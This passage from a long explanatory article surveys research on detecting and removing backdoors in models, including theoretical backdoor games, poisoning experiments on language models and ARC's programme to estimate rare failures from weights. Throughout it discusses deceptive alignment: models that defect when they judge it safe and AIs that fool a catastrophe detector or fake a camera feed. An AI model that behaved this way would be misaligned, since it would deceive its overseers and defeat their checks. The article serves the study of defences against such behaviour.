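5. The defender accepts or rejects. Accepting is right in the first case and rejecting in the second.

If D is uniform over a million inputs and ε is 0.001, the attacker may change the output on up to 1,000 inputs, and the trigger must be one of them. The defender has a complete description of the function and can evaluate it on random inputs from D, but has no clean copy of f. The class F is "ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ" if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, where random guessing wins half the time.

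### Why the trigger is random

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger. Without this rule, defence can fail completely. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, each of which returns 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Let D be uniform over the roughly one million 20-bit inputs.

Suppose the attacker could see x* before choosing either function. The attacker could then let f be the indicator function whose special input is x*, and let f* be one with some other random special input. These two functions differ only on those two inputs. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor from f instead of inserting one into f*. Whichever function the defender receives, it has a random special input and comes with a second, unrelated random input. The two cases look exactly alike, so no amount of computation helps the defender tell them apart.

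Under the actual rules, the trigger will almost certainly be an input on which f returns 0. The backdoored function must return 1 on the trigger, so the trigger has to be that function's special input. A defender who rejects whenever the function returns 1 will lose only about once in a million games.

### Unlimited computation

How well an unlimited defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. For example, three inputs can be labelled with 0s and 1s in eight ways, so the VC dimension is at least 3 if F contains a function for each of the eight labellings of some three inputs. Indicator functions have VC dimension 1 because they can give a single input either label but can't give the label 1 to two inputs at once. The VC dimension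 of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center.

Writing d for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)). The symbol Θ means that, for large d, the defender's chance of losing lies between two constant multiples of dε until it reaches one half. Their proof supplies the constants. Some method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no method can guarantee more than 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, except that guessing always achieves one half. For a class with d = 1,000, this gives:

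| ε | Confidence that some method achieves | Confidence that no method can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

Defence is therefore reliable only if ε is far below 1/d. To see why it fails otherwise, suppose the class can label 1,000 inputs in every possible way. The attacker gives 999 of them probability ε each, puts the remaining probability on the last one, and labels the 999 at random. If the trigger is one of the 999, the attacker reverses its label. The new labelling is as random as the original, so the defender can only guess. With ε at 1 in 100,000, the trigger is one of the 999 in about 1% of games, and the defender loses half of those.

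When ε is small enough, the defender can win by predicting what the original function would have returned. The method adapts earlier work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data:

1. Draw a batch of slightly fewer than m random inputs, with m about 1/(5ε), and label them using the given function.
2. Apply a learning algorithm to this batch alone to predict the function's value on the given input.
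3. Repeat with many fresh batches.
4. Reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the value that the function actually returns.

With d = 1,000 and ε at one in a million, each batch contains about 200,000 inputs. If the defender has the backdoored function, the chance that a batch includes any input where it differs from the original is at most 20%. From a batch with no such input, the algorithm learns what it would have learned from the original function. With 2,000 batches, the chance that a quarter or more of the votes come from batches that include such an input is below 1 in 20,000.

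Voting is less useful against the learning algorithm's own errors. The best algorithm for this purpose is wrong on at most a fraction d/m of random inputs, or 0.5% here. But it may be wrong about the same inputs every time, and then all 2,000 votes are wrong. These errors account for nearly all of the 1.5% chance of losing.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender that picks a random function from F, strongly favouring those that agree with the given function on most inputs, and rejects if the two differ on the given input. This method doesn't learn the function again. With a suitable way of picking, the chance of losing is at most a constant times dε log(1/(dε)), which is only slightly worse.

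### Polynomial time

The best learning algorithm takes exponential time, so a practical defender needs a faster algorithm. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, in the standard sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any function in it from random labelled examples. For any distribution, the algorithm must with high probability produce a rule that is wrong on at most a chosen small fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time defender can win with any desired confidence 1 − δ, provided ε is below one over some polynomial in n and 1/δ.

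Efficient learnability implies efficient defendability, because the defender can use the fast learning algorithm in the voting method. The proof uses only 922 votes for 99% confidence.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if programs may consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues consider a class of 2ⁿ functions, each of which reads its outputs from a different part of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, since a random function's value on one input reveals nothing about its value on another. But any two of these functions almost certainly differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker has no valid backdoored function f* to choose, and a defender who always accepts will win.

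That result is rather trivial, so they add a version in which the attacker always has a move. Each function may now make an exception for one input, which its description lists openly. The functions still cannot be learned efficiently, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some class of ordinary programs without the random table is also efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. They have no natural example of such a class. One candidate is shallow circuits, in which the longest chain of gates grows only as the logarithm of n. Under standard assumptions these are not efficiently learnable, but nobody knows whether they are efficiently defendable.

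General polynomial-size circuits can express essentially anything a neural network computes. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an attacker can backdoor such circuits so that no polynomial-time defender can do usefully better than guessing at detecting the backdoor. The backdoored function differs from the original only on the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computation could easily detect the same attack. With 100-bit inputs, changing the function on a single input makes ε about 10⁻³⁰. Even if the VC dimension were a billion, the voting method would lose less than once in 10¹⁹ games. The circuit contains all the information needed to detect the trigger, but an efficient defender can't extract it.

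Limiting the attacker to polynomial time, which helped in the coding problem, would not help here either, because the attack itself runs in polynomial time.

### Decision trees and defences that read the mechanism

For some classes of functions, the defender can check for a backdoor much faster than by relearning the function. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time, branches left or right depending on its value, and returns the 0 or 1 at the leaf it reaches. If all inputs are equally likely, a defender can check a decision tree in about the time it takes to evaluate it once. The defender follows the given input to its leaf, counts the distinct bits read along the way, and rejects if there are too many.

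Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is just under 10⁻¹⁰, and the defender wants 99% confidence. The method then rejects any input whose path asks about 17 or more bits. It works for the following reasons:

- A random input reaches a leaf that depends on k bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ. For k of 17 or more, this is below 1 in 100,000. The original tree has at most 1,000 leaves, so a random input reaches one this deep at most 1% of the time.
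- Suppose the trigger's path depends on a bits in the original tree and b bits in the backdoored one. Any input that matches the trigger on all of those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees differ on at least a fraction 2^(−(a+b)) of inputs.
- That fraction can't exceed ε, so a + b must be at least 34. The trigger is random, so a is at most 16 in at least 99% of games. In those games b is at least 18, and the defender rejects.

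This defence never runs the tree on any other input. Algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples at least proportional to the size of the problem, and no one knows whether any efficient algorithm can learn these trees from random examples alone.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it uses the way the function computes its output. This idea is harder to apply to other functions. For a formula built from logic gates, a defender might look for gates that receive a combination of inputs that is very unlikely on random data. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. Its backdoor responds to only one input out of 2ⁿ, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination with probability at least 1/8. The formula can be rewritten in an equivalent form where one part is active only when the first n − 1 bits are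 all 1, which is extremely rare. A mechanistic defence may therefore have to simplify a function before inspecting it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer may not need to detect the trigger. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none. In their example, a tax office buys a model for spotting fraudulent returns. The model is 90% accurate on ordinary returns, but its maker can sell tax evaders small changes to their returns, such as a different way of writing the address. These changes make the model approve the returns.

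The approach goes back to 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions. To find 47 + 35, a user picks a random number, say 62, and asks three other questions. The program should answer that 47 + 62 is 09, that 35 − 62 is 73, and that 9 + 73 is 82, the sum the user wanted. If the three answers are wrong independently, all three are right about 61% of the time. A majority vote over 101 random choices of the number is wrong about 1% of the time, even if the program always gets 47 + 35 wrong when asked directly.

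An attacker could defeat this simple version by corrupting every question that contains 47, with little effect on overall accuracy. In a secure method, every question must look, on its own, like an ordinary random input. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this when the inputs are uniform over a known convex region and the correct answers are close to a linear function of n variables. To find the answer for an input x*, they choose two random points on a straight line with x*, so that each point separately has the same distribution as ordinary inputs. They ask the model about both points, use the line through its two answers to estimate the answer at x*, repeat this with new points, and take the median of the estimates.

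The number of questions doesn't depend on n, whereas training a new linear model would take a number of samples at least proportional to n. But extending the line magnifies errors. In the basic version, the model must be accurate to within 1/(20n) on most inputs, or 0.0005 when n is 100, to give an answer accurate to within 1 unit.

Another of their methods replaces the whole model. It applies when the correct answers are close to a weighted combination of a few simple patterns, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s among certain input bits is odd or even. Shallow decision trees meet this condition. Even a backdoored model must reflect all the important patterns if it is accurate, so the defender can use it to find them. The defender then estimates their weights from trusted data, and the attacker has no influence on the result.

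Goldwasser and colleagues define success as producing essentially the same output whichever accurate model the defender started with. The output can still be wrong on a particular input, but the attacker can't have chosen that error. Their setting reverses some of the main conditions of the backdoor game:

| | Backdoor game | Removal without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Input in question | random | chosen by the attacker |
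| Distribution and correct answers | chosen by the attacker | fixed by nature, with a known simple structure |
| Access to the model | complete description | inputs and outputs only |
| Trusted labelled data | none | needed for some methods |
| Goal | notice that the output has changed | give an answer the attacker didn't influence |

These methods work even when the attacker chooses the input, so in principle they would work against a model that behaves well on ordinary inputs and defects on a rare one it chooses. But the guarantee holds only if the correct answers have a certain structure, and the defender can't always check that they do. For example, nobody has shown that whether a research plan is safe is close to a linear function, or that a developer could work out the answer for one plan from answers about random other plans. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary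 evidence that the approach might eventually work on real models.

### Backdoors that enter through training data

The attacker in the circuit theorem writes the backdoored function directly. In many attacks on real models, the attacker instead poisons the training data by adding misleading examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who poisons the data can't use cryptography to hide the rule for recognising triggers.

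The argument assumes that the rule affects training only through the labels on the examples. If the trained model recognises new triggers, training has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can learn it by running the same procedure. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training will fail too. A secret key doesn't change this, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

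Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, whether a list was a trigger depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with secret weights. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86–94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models with 85–93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples, scoring 82–87% on them, but hadn't learned a rule that worked on new ones.

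Backdoors from earlier research showed the same pattern. For one triggered by a particular sentence structure, the attacker's accuracy was 86% and the defender's was 84%. For another triggered by writing style, the attacker's was 79% and the defender's was 80%.

The defender's difficulty is obtaining labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko tried generating them with an existing method for searching a backdoored model for likely triggers. When a trigger had to contain one or two secret strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000. A developer worried about deceptive alignment would be in a worse position, since a model that has never defected provides no examples of what makes it defect.

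### How well the analogy holds

The negative result for circuits rules out an efficient defence that works for every circuit, but not one that works for the networks that training tends to produce. Anyone proposing such a defence would have to identify how those networks differ from arbitrary circuits. The Alignment Research Center thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction in the proof. It finds it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since people already find most networks very hard to interpret.

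Kaneko's result gives a reason to expect less obfuscation in one narrow case, but it doesn't cover deceptive alignment. In deceptive alignment, the labels contain no rule for when to defect. The model would develop that rule through its own reasoning about training, and the developers' data would reward only good behavior. There may be another way around obfuscation. A defender who knew the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger in the circuit construction, and developers can observe how training builds a model.

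The assumption that the trigger is random is a more serious problem for the positive results. A deceptive model would defect when its reasoning indicated that defection was safe, and the inputs that led it there would not be a random draw from the training distribution D. The voting defence depends heavily on the random draw, because its learning algorithm is accurate only on average over D. If the algorithm is wrong on 0.5% of inputs, a random trigger will rarely be one of them, but an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for one of those inputs. An input unlike anything in training might have zero probability under D, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

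Relearning the model could also reproduce the deception. The defender's new models would learn from the deceptive model's good behaviour on D, much as the deceptive model learned from good behaviour in training. Whatever made deception likely the first time could do so again, and then every vote would be for the defection. Christiano and colleagues themselves say that the voting defence "may be exploiting the flaw in our analogy". The Alignment Research Center extends the concern to other methods that replace a strange function with a more normal one, because a preference for simple or general strategies might favour deceptive models.

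It argues that the condition on ε would hold in practice. If the deceptive and aligned models disagreed often during training, training would remove the deceptive behaviour, so ε should be small compared with 1/d. The constants weaken this argument. Suppose developers train on 20 examples per parameter and d equals the number of parameters. With ε = 1/(20d), the models would disagree on about one training example, which might well be too few for training to remove the behaviour. But 15dε would then be 0.75, and the proved bound would guarantee nothing better than a coin toss. A 99% guarantee needs ε to be at most 1/(1,500d). A model that reliably recognises training could defect even less often than that, but the argument from training doesn't show that it would.

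The Alignment Research Center suggests changing the game to fit deceptive alignment better. For example, the game could require the original function to come from a dataset, or let the attacker choose any trigger that passes some test that takes a lot of computation. The basic difficulty is that an attacker with no restrictions always wins, but any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences. A deceptive model has to compute whether it is in training, and some part of its computation must differ when the result is that it isn't. A defender who could recognise this difference wouldn't need a random trigger or a newly trained model, which might also be deceptive. The researchers also see promise in sampling functions close to the given one. Developers might approximate this by making small random changes to a network's weights,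 and it might even flag strange behaviour already present in the original function. But so far, their only natural example of a mechanistic defence with a proof is the one for decision trees, which requires uniform inputs.

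## Estimating rare failures from a model's weights

The decision-tree defence judges a single input by looking at how the function handles it. Developers might also be able to examine a model's weights and estimate how often it will fail over all the inputs it could receive, even if the failures are too rare to show up in tests. This is now ARC's main aim. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview from 2026, developers would:

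1. Watch the model's training and record each new piece of structure as training adds it to the weights.
2. Turn the record into advice for an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Use this algorithm, with a description of the inputs the model will receive, to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to make the estimate smaller.

Ordinary training can't correct a failure that never occurs in training. But an estimate calculated from the model's weights could still reveal the risk of such a failure, and gradient descent could then adjust the weights to reduce that risk.

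Estimating the probability of a catastrophic output requires a precise definition of "catastrophic". The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector, perhaps a team of AI systems, that investigates each output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector may be too slow to run on every output after deployment, so developers need to estimate how often it would return 1.

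Suppose a model fails only when three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one failure. But if an analysis of the model shows that the conditions are independent, developers can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply the estimates.

### Sampling and mechanistic estimation

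ARC wants "mechanistic" estimators, meaning that they never assume unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of the term. The overview explains the idea with the Liouville function λ, which is +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors, and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, λ(10) is +1 because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion.

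A sampling estimator evaluates λ on random numbers and returns the average. If 520 of 1,000 values are +1 and 480 are −1, their sum is 40 and the estimate is 0.04.

A mechanistic estimator can start from two assumptions, that λ is +1 about half the time and that its values on different numbers are unrelated, so its first estimate is zero. Evaluating λ on the same 1,000 numbers gives information about those numbers only, even though they were chosen at random, so the estimate becomes 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. The two methods differ only in their assumptions about the billion or so numbers that weren't evaluated.

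If the assumptions are right, the second method is far more accurate. The average of 2³⁰ unrelated values of +1 and −1 is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, while an average of 1,000 samples is typically off by about 0.03.

Mathematicians have proved the first assumption but not the second. If some pattern made λ equal +1 much more often on large numbers, sampling would detect it, but the mechanistic estimate would be badly wrong. ARC answers that such a pattern would have a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

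In an extreme example from *Competing with sampling*, a simple argument suggests that a function's average is 0, but the function returns 1 on all 100 inputs checked. A sampling estimator would return 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, unless it had advice explaining why the function always returns 1. ARC doesn't want good test results to count as evidence about untested inputs, because a deceptive model also behaves well on every test input. The mechanistic estimate still seems perverse when the function really is constant.

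### The matching sampling principle

When N samples are used to estimate any model's average output, the expected squared error is the output's variance divided by N. ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that mechanistic estimation can always do at least as well. The overview's average-case version is that, for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on average over randomly initialized networks of that architecture. The estimator may be wrong about some of these networks, and this version doesn't cover trained ones.

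The 2025 version covers every network, but it gives the estimator help:

- For every architecture, there is an estimator such that
- for every setting of the weights, there is an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than the weights, such that
- for every ε, the estimator takes about as long as running the network 1/ε² times and has a mean squared error no larger than sampling would have with 1/ε² samples.

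An explanation could satisfy these conditions by containing the answer. To prevent this, ARC gives the network a second, random input that specifies the question. The explanation can't depend on the question, and the estimator has to be accurate only on average over questions. This version is worst-case in the weights and average-case in the questions.

The argument for the principle is that anything sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that the circuit uses the same input twice. For instance, "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" is true for 1/8 of inputs, but multiplying probabilities as if the two halves were independent gives 1/16. The explanation could include the fact that x₂ is repeated.

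The output might instead depend only on the first ten bits and happen to be 1 for about 49% of their 1,024 combinations, for no further reason. An explanation that only ten bits matter would let the estimator check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the evaluations that sampling needed.

### Passing cumulants through a network

ARC's most developed result is for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then passes each result through a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of a randomly weighted network over Gaussian inputs, without running any inputs through the network. The algorithm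 uses the particular network's weights, but its guarantee applies to the squared error averaged over possible weights.

The algorithm describes each layer's activity by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian, and all of them are zero if it is exactly Gaussian. The algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K:

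1. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has a variance of 1, and all other cumulants are 0.
2. At each matrix multiplication, it combines the cumulants according to the weights.
3. At each nonlinear function, it approximates the function by a polynomial and uses a formula to estimate the cumulants of the results.
4. At the output, it returns the estimated means.

A tiny network shows why the higher cumulants matter. Suppose a and b are the ReLUs of two independent standard Gaussian inputs, and the output is ReLU(0.5a − 0.3b). Each of a and b has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so 0.5a − 0.3b has mean 0.080 and variance 0.116. If it were Gaussian, the average output would be 0.179. The true average is 0.156, so ignoring the higher cumulants makes the estimate about 15% too high. In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms and is much closer to Gaussian, so the corrections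 are small.

Wu and colleagues show that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width of the network. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the error by eight. Their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling, as long as ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Its advantage grows with the width. They prove these results for networks with polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers.

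Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks, measuring computation in arithmetic operations. At width 256 and with equal computation, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it fell behind sampling once K reached 4. They don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. Their current program also spends most of its running time on minor operations that hardly affect the operation count, so the method saves less actual time than the count suggests.

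To test their algorithm on rare events, researchers changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it returned 1 only if a number exceeded 3. They compared the algorithm with sampling that used a similar amount of computation, enough for 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was still under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, around two in a million. It remained better than every alternative tested until the probability was nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

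This is strong evidence that a model's weights can be used to estimate a failure rate too low for any practical test to detect. But the "failure" is a single number crossing a threshold in an untrained network. Earlier work on small transformers, the type of network used in language models, was less favourable. In his 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC reported that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which looks for inputs likely to cause the failure.

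The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also matches sampling on several mathematical problems, including estimating how many solutions a random logic puzzle has and how much of space satisfies a list of random linear conditions. Both results are again about random instances.

Wu and colleagues also trained a network directly on the estimate. They adjusted a "student" of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, without running examples through either. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimator became less reliable as the student's weights stopped being random.

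### Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for trained networks depends on a broader belief, taken from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find out why. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this belief into a conjecture about circuits.

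The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs. Each takes and returns 3n bits. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random rearrangement of all 30-bit strings would send about 1,024 of them to outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it would send none of them to such outputs is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since its output ends in n ones whenever its input ends in n zeros.

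ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker, which reads a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the checker accepts;
- for 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that the checker accepts.

The first condition is worst-case and the second is average-case. The checker can't rely on testing the circuit on random inputs, because for n = 100, each test of a typical circuit has only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding a violation.

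Without the 1% allowance, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a problem in NP has no solution, some short proof shows this. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP = coNP. With the allowance, an explanation only has to make the property plausible. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has roughly a 37% chance of having the property. The checker must accept this structure as an explanation because some of these circuits have the property, so it will also accept it for some that don't.

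Nobody has proved the conjecture, and ARC thinks that if it is true, it probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even if true, it would guarantee that explanations exist but not that anyone can find them. ARC says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change direction, if the conjecture turned out to be false.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks, where the surprising property is that no input from some set makes all the outputs negative. This is surprising only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are almost independent. They find that this holds for wide, deep random networks when the activation function averages zero over Gaussian inputs. Ordinary ReLU doesn't meet this condition, but ReLU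 shifted down by about 0.4 does. They don't take a side on the conjecture, but they think that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would suggest that inscrutable circuits are common and probably occur inside AI models.

### Making an unusual network typical

A trained network has very unusual weights compared with a random one, so an estimator designed for random networks may be badly wrong about it. ARC proposes finding a different distribution from which the trained network would be a typical draw.

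For example, a string of a million bits with 700,000 ones would be astonishing from a fair coin but ordinary from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Knowing this bias also lets us compress the string to about 881,000 bits. The bias is the only structure in the string that needs explaining.

The structure of a network would be much more complicated, perhaps a program that builds the weights from random numbers. *Competing with sampling* outlines one approach:

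1. Design an estimator that works without advice for random programs.
2. Find a shorter program that quickly reconstructs the trained network and then runs it.
3. Apply the estimator to the shorter program.

ARC hopes that if nobody can compress that program any further, it has no structure left that could mislead the estimator. The method would then turn a worst-case problem about a network selected by training into an average-case one. ARC hasn't proved that structure always allows this kind of compression, or that anyone could find the compressed program in a reasonable time.

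A short program can specify all the weights of AlphaZero, an AI system that learned board games by playing against itself. The program needs only the rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random numbers used in training. One difficulty is that running it means repeating the whole training. ARC suggests that useful advice might instead be a series of programs, each longer than the last and faster to run.

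The first trained network that ARC seriously tried to analyze has two layers. The first is random and very wide, and the second is trained by gradient descent. Passing low-order cumulants forward may fail here, because training can make the high-order ones large. ARC instead describes the network by a polynomial and supplies the coefficients as advice. It believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training, but in 2025 it was still working out how to efficiently turn them into an estimate. In the 2026 overview, ARC acknowledges that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

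### Why the programme watches training

Even a simple structure could be hidden in a network's weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. If someone obfuscated a model's weights, no efficient analysis could reliably recover how the model works, just as no efficient defender can detect the circuit backdoors described in the previous section. An estimator given only the finished weights would therefore have no worst-case guarantee.

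Training, however, builds the model in small steps. ARC wants a second algorithm to run alongside training and add a matching piece of advice whenever the model learns something. For example, a model might learn that some chemical would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. People who didn't know this might approve a plan to use the chemical. The advice would include the same fact, so the estimated probability of catastrophe would reflect it. ARC thinks it is probably infeasible to extract everything a model knows from its finished weights, but probably possible to do so during training.

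A "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle formalizes this. For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that sees the same random choices and takes at most a constant factor more time. The estimator has to match sampling on average over those random choices. If explaining takes exactly as long as training, the total computing time doubles, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

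The training record can also contain information that the weights don't. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. Nothing in this network's structure explains the high average. An algorithm with access to the selection process could report the high average, but the estimator couldn't quickly check the report. ARC accepts such unverified advice because developers would design the algorithm that produces it, and the guarantee would cover that algorithm's output.

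This approach works only for developers who control training from the start. A company that receives a finished model would have no record of its training to use. And because the guarantee is an average over training runs, the estimate could still be very poor on a rare run.

### Objections from a former researcher

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends three critical posts by David Matolcsi, who worked there until January 2025. In the first post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi says ARC researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success and his own estimate is much lower.

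Matolcsi worries most about facts that a model simply learns from data. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and nothing in its weights explains why the text did. Any explanation of the model must therefore include some facts without explaining them. But if it includes "this model behaves well when asked to" in the same way, it offers no protection against deception. Matolcsi didn't see how to separate the facts that can be left unexplained from those that can't.

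One researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the line had become much clearer. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. If two chess programs play each other, for instance, the estimator should calculate how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning, without playing any games. ARC would leave only facts about the source of the data unexplained, and would prefer those facts to be as simple as possible. It is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the fact that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model.

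Matolcsi also feared that the search for explanations would focus on the wrong things. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding what connects them. A search that rewarded deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering gravity before it reached the model's plans to deceive. According to the same reply, ARC no longer intends to choose what to explain. It wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure training has produced. The estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation on each question. The problem of choosing what to explain remains for facts about the outside world.

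The reply makes the programme easier to test, because a failure to explain a chess program could no longer be blamed on the data. It also makes the programme more ambitious, and the results so far, mostly on random networks, are weak evidence that it can succeed.

Another objection concerns explanations that refer to goals. People expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and want to stock the shelves. A similar explanation for the SmartVault, that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond, would be equally true whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the video. The same problem arises if the AI builds another AI to do the job. The 2026 reply concedes that ARC can't guarantee that the second AI would be aligned.

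A different reply from within ARC listed its author's most serious concerns, including that small estimates may be "lost in the noise". If a calculation's errors add up to about one in a million, the result can't distinguish a failure probability of one in a trillion from zero, or from one in two million.

### What is still missing

Training a model to lower the estimate can make the model safer, but gradient descent can also lower the estimate by finding weights for which it is too low. A guarantee averaged over random networks doesn't rule this out, since it allows large errors on a few networks and training might lead to one of them. The overview therefore calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator. Updating the advice throughout training is supposed to make the estimator robust, but ARC hasn't yet shown that it does.

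ARC also needs a way to handle real inputs. The proofs for perceptrons assume Gaussian inputs, but nobody has a formula for the inputs users will type. ARC would use samples to learn about the inputs and then calculate how the model responds to them. If the inputs came from a Gaussian distribution with an unknown mean, for example, developers could estimate the mean from data and use it to calculate the model's average output. ARC considers sampling acceptable here because nature, unlike a trained model, hasn't been optimised to look good to people. ARC has spent very little time on the details of this approach.

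Even less work has gone into deciding what the model should be trained to do. The plan needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, and the overview describes this as the most neglected part of the programme.

The catastrophe detector is another weak point, because a capable model might learn to fool it. ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection as a remedy. Developers would explain why the detector normally returns 0, then flag any input on which it returns 0 for some other reason. Training would penalize both catastrophes and flagged inputs. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, so this method would flag a fake even if it looked perfect.

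According to the overview, nobody has stated "for some other reason" as a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone given serious evidence for one. Its author can't say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. Most of this work is on hold while ARC studies why models perform well. Until someone has a usable definition of the phrase, even a perfect estimator would give only the probability that the detector raises an alarm. If an AI always stole the diamond and left a convincing fake, the estimator could correctly put that probability at one in a trillion.

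## What changes if AI failures are inconsistent and not strategic

ARC wants to estimate failure rates from a model's weights because a deceptive model could pass every test. If AI systems instead failed at random, developers could learn much more from ordinary testing and catch many errors by asking several systems the same question. They would gain less if a failure in one run or system made failures in others more likely.

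### The hot mess hypothesis

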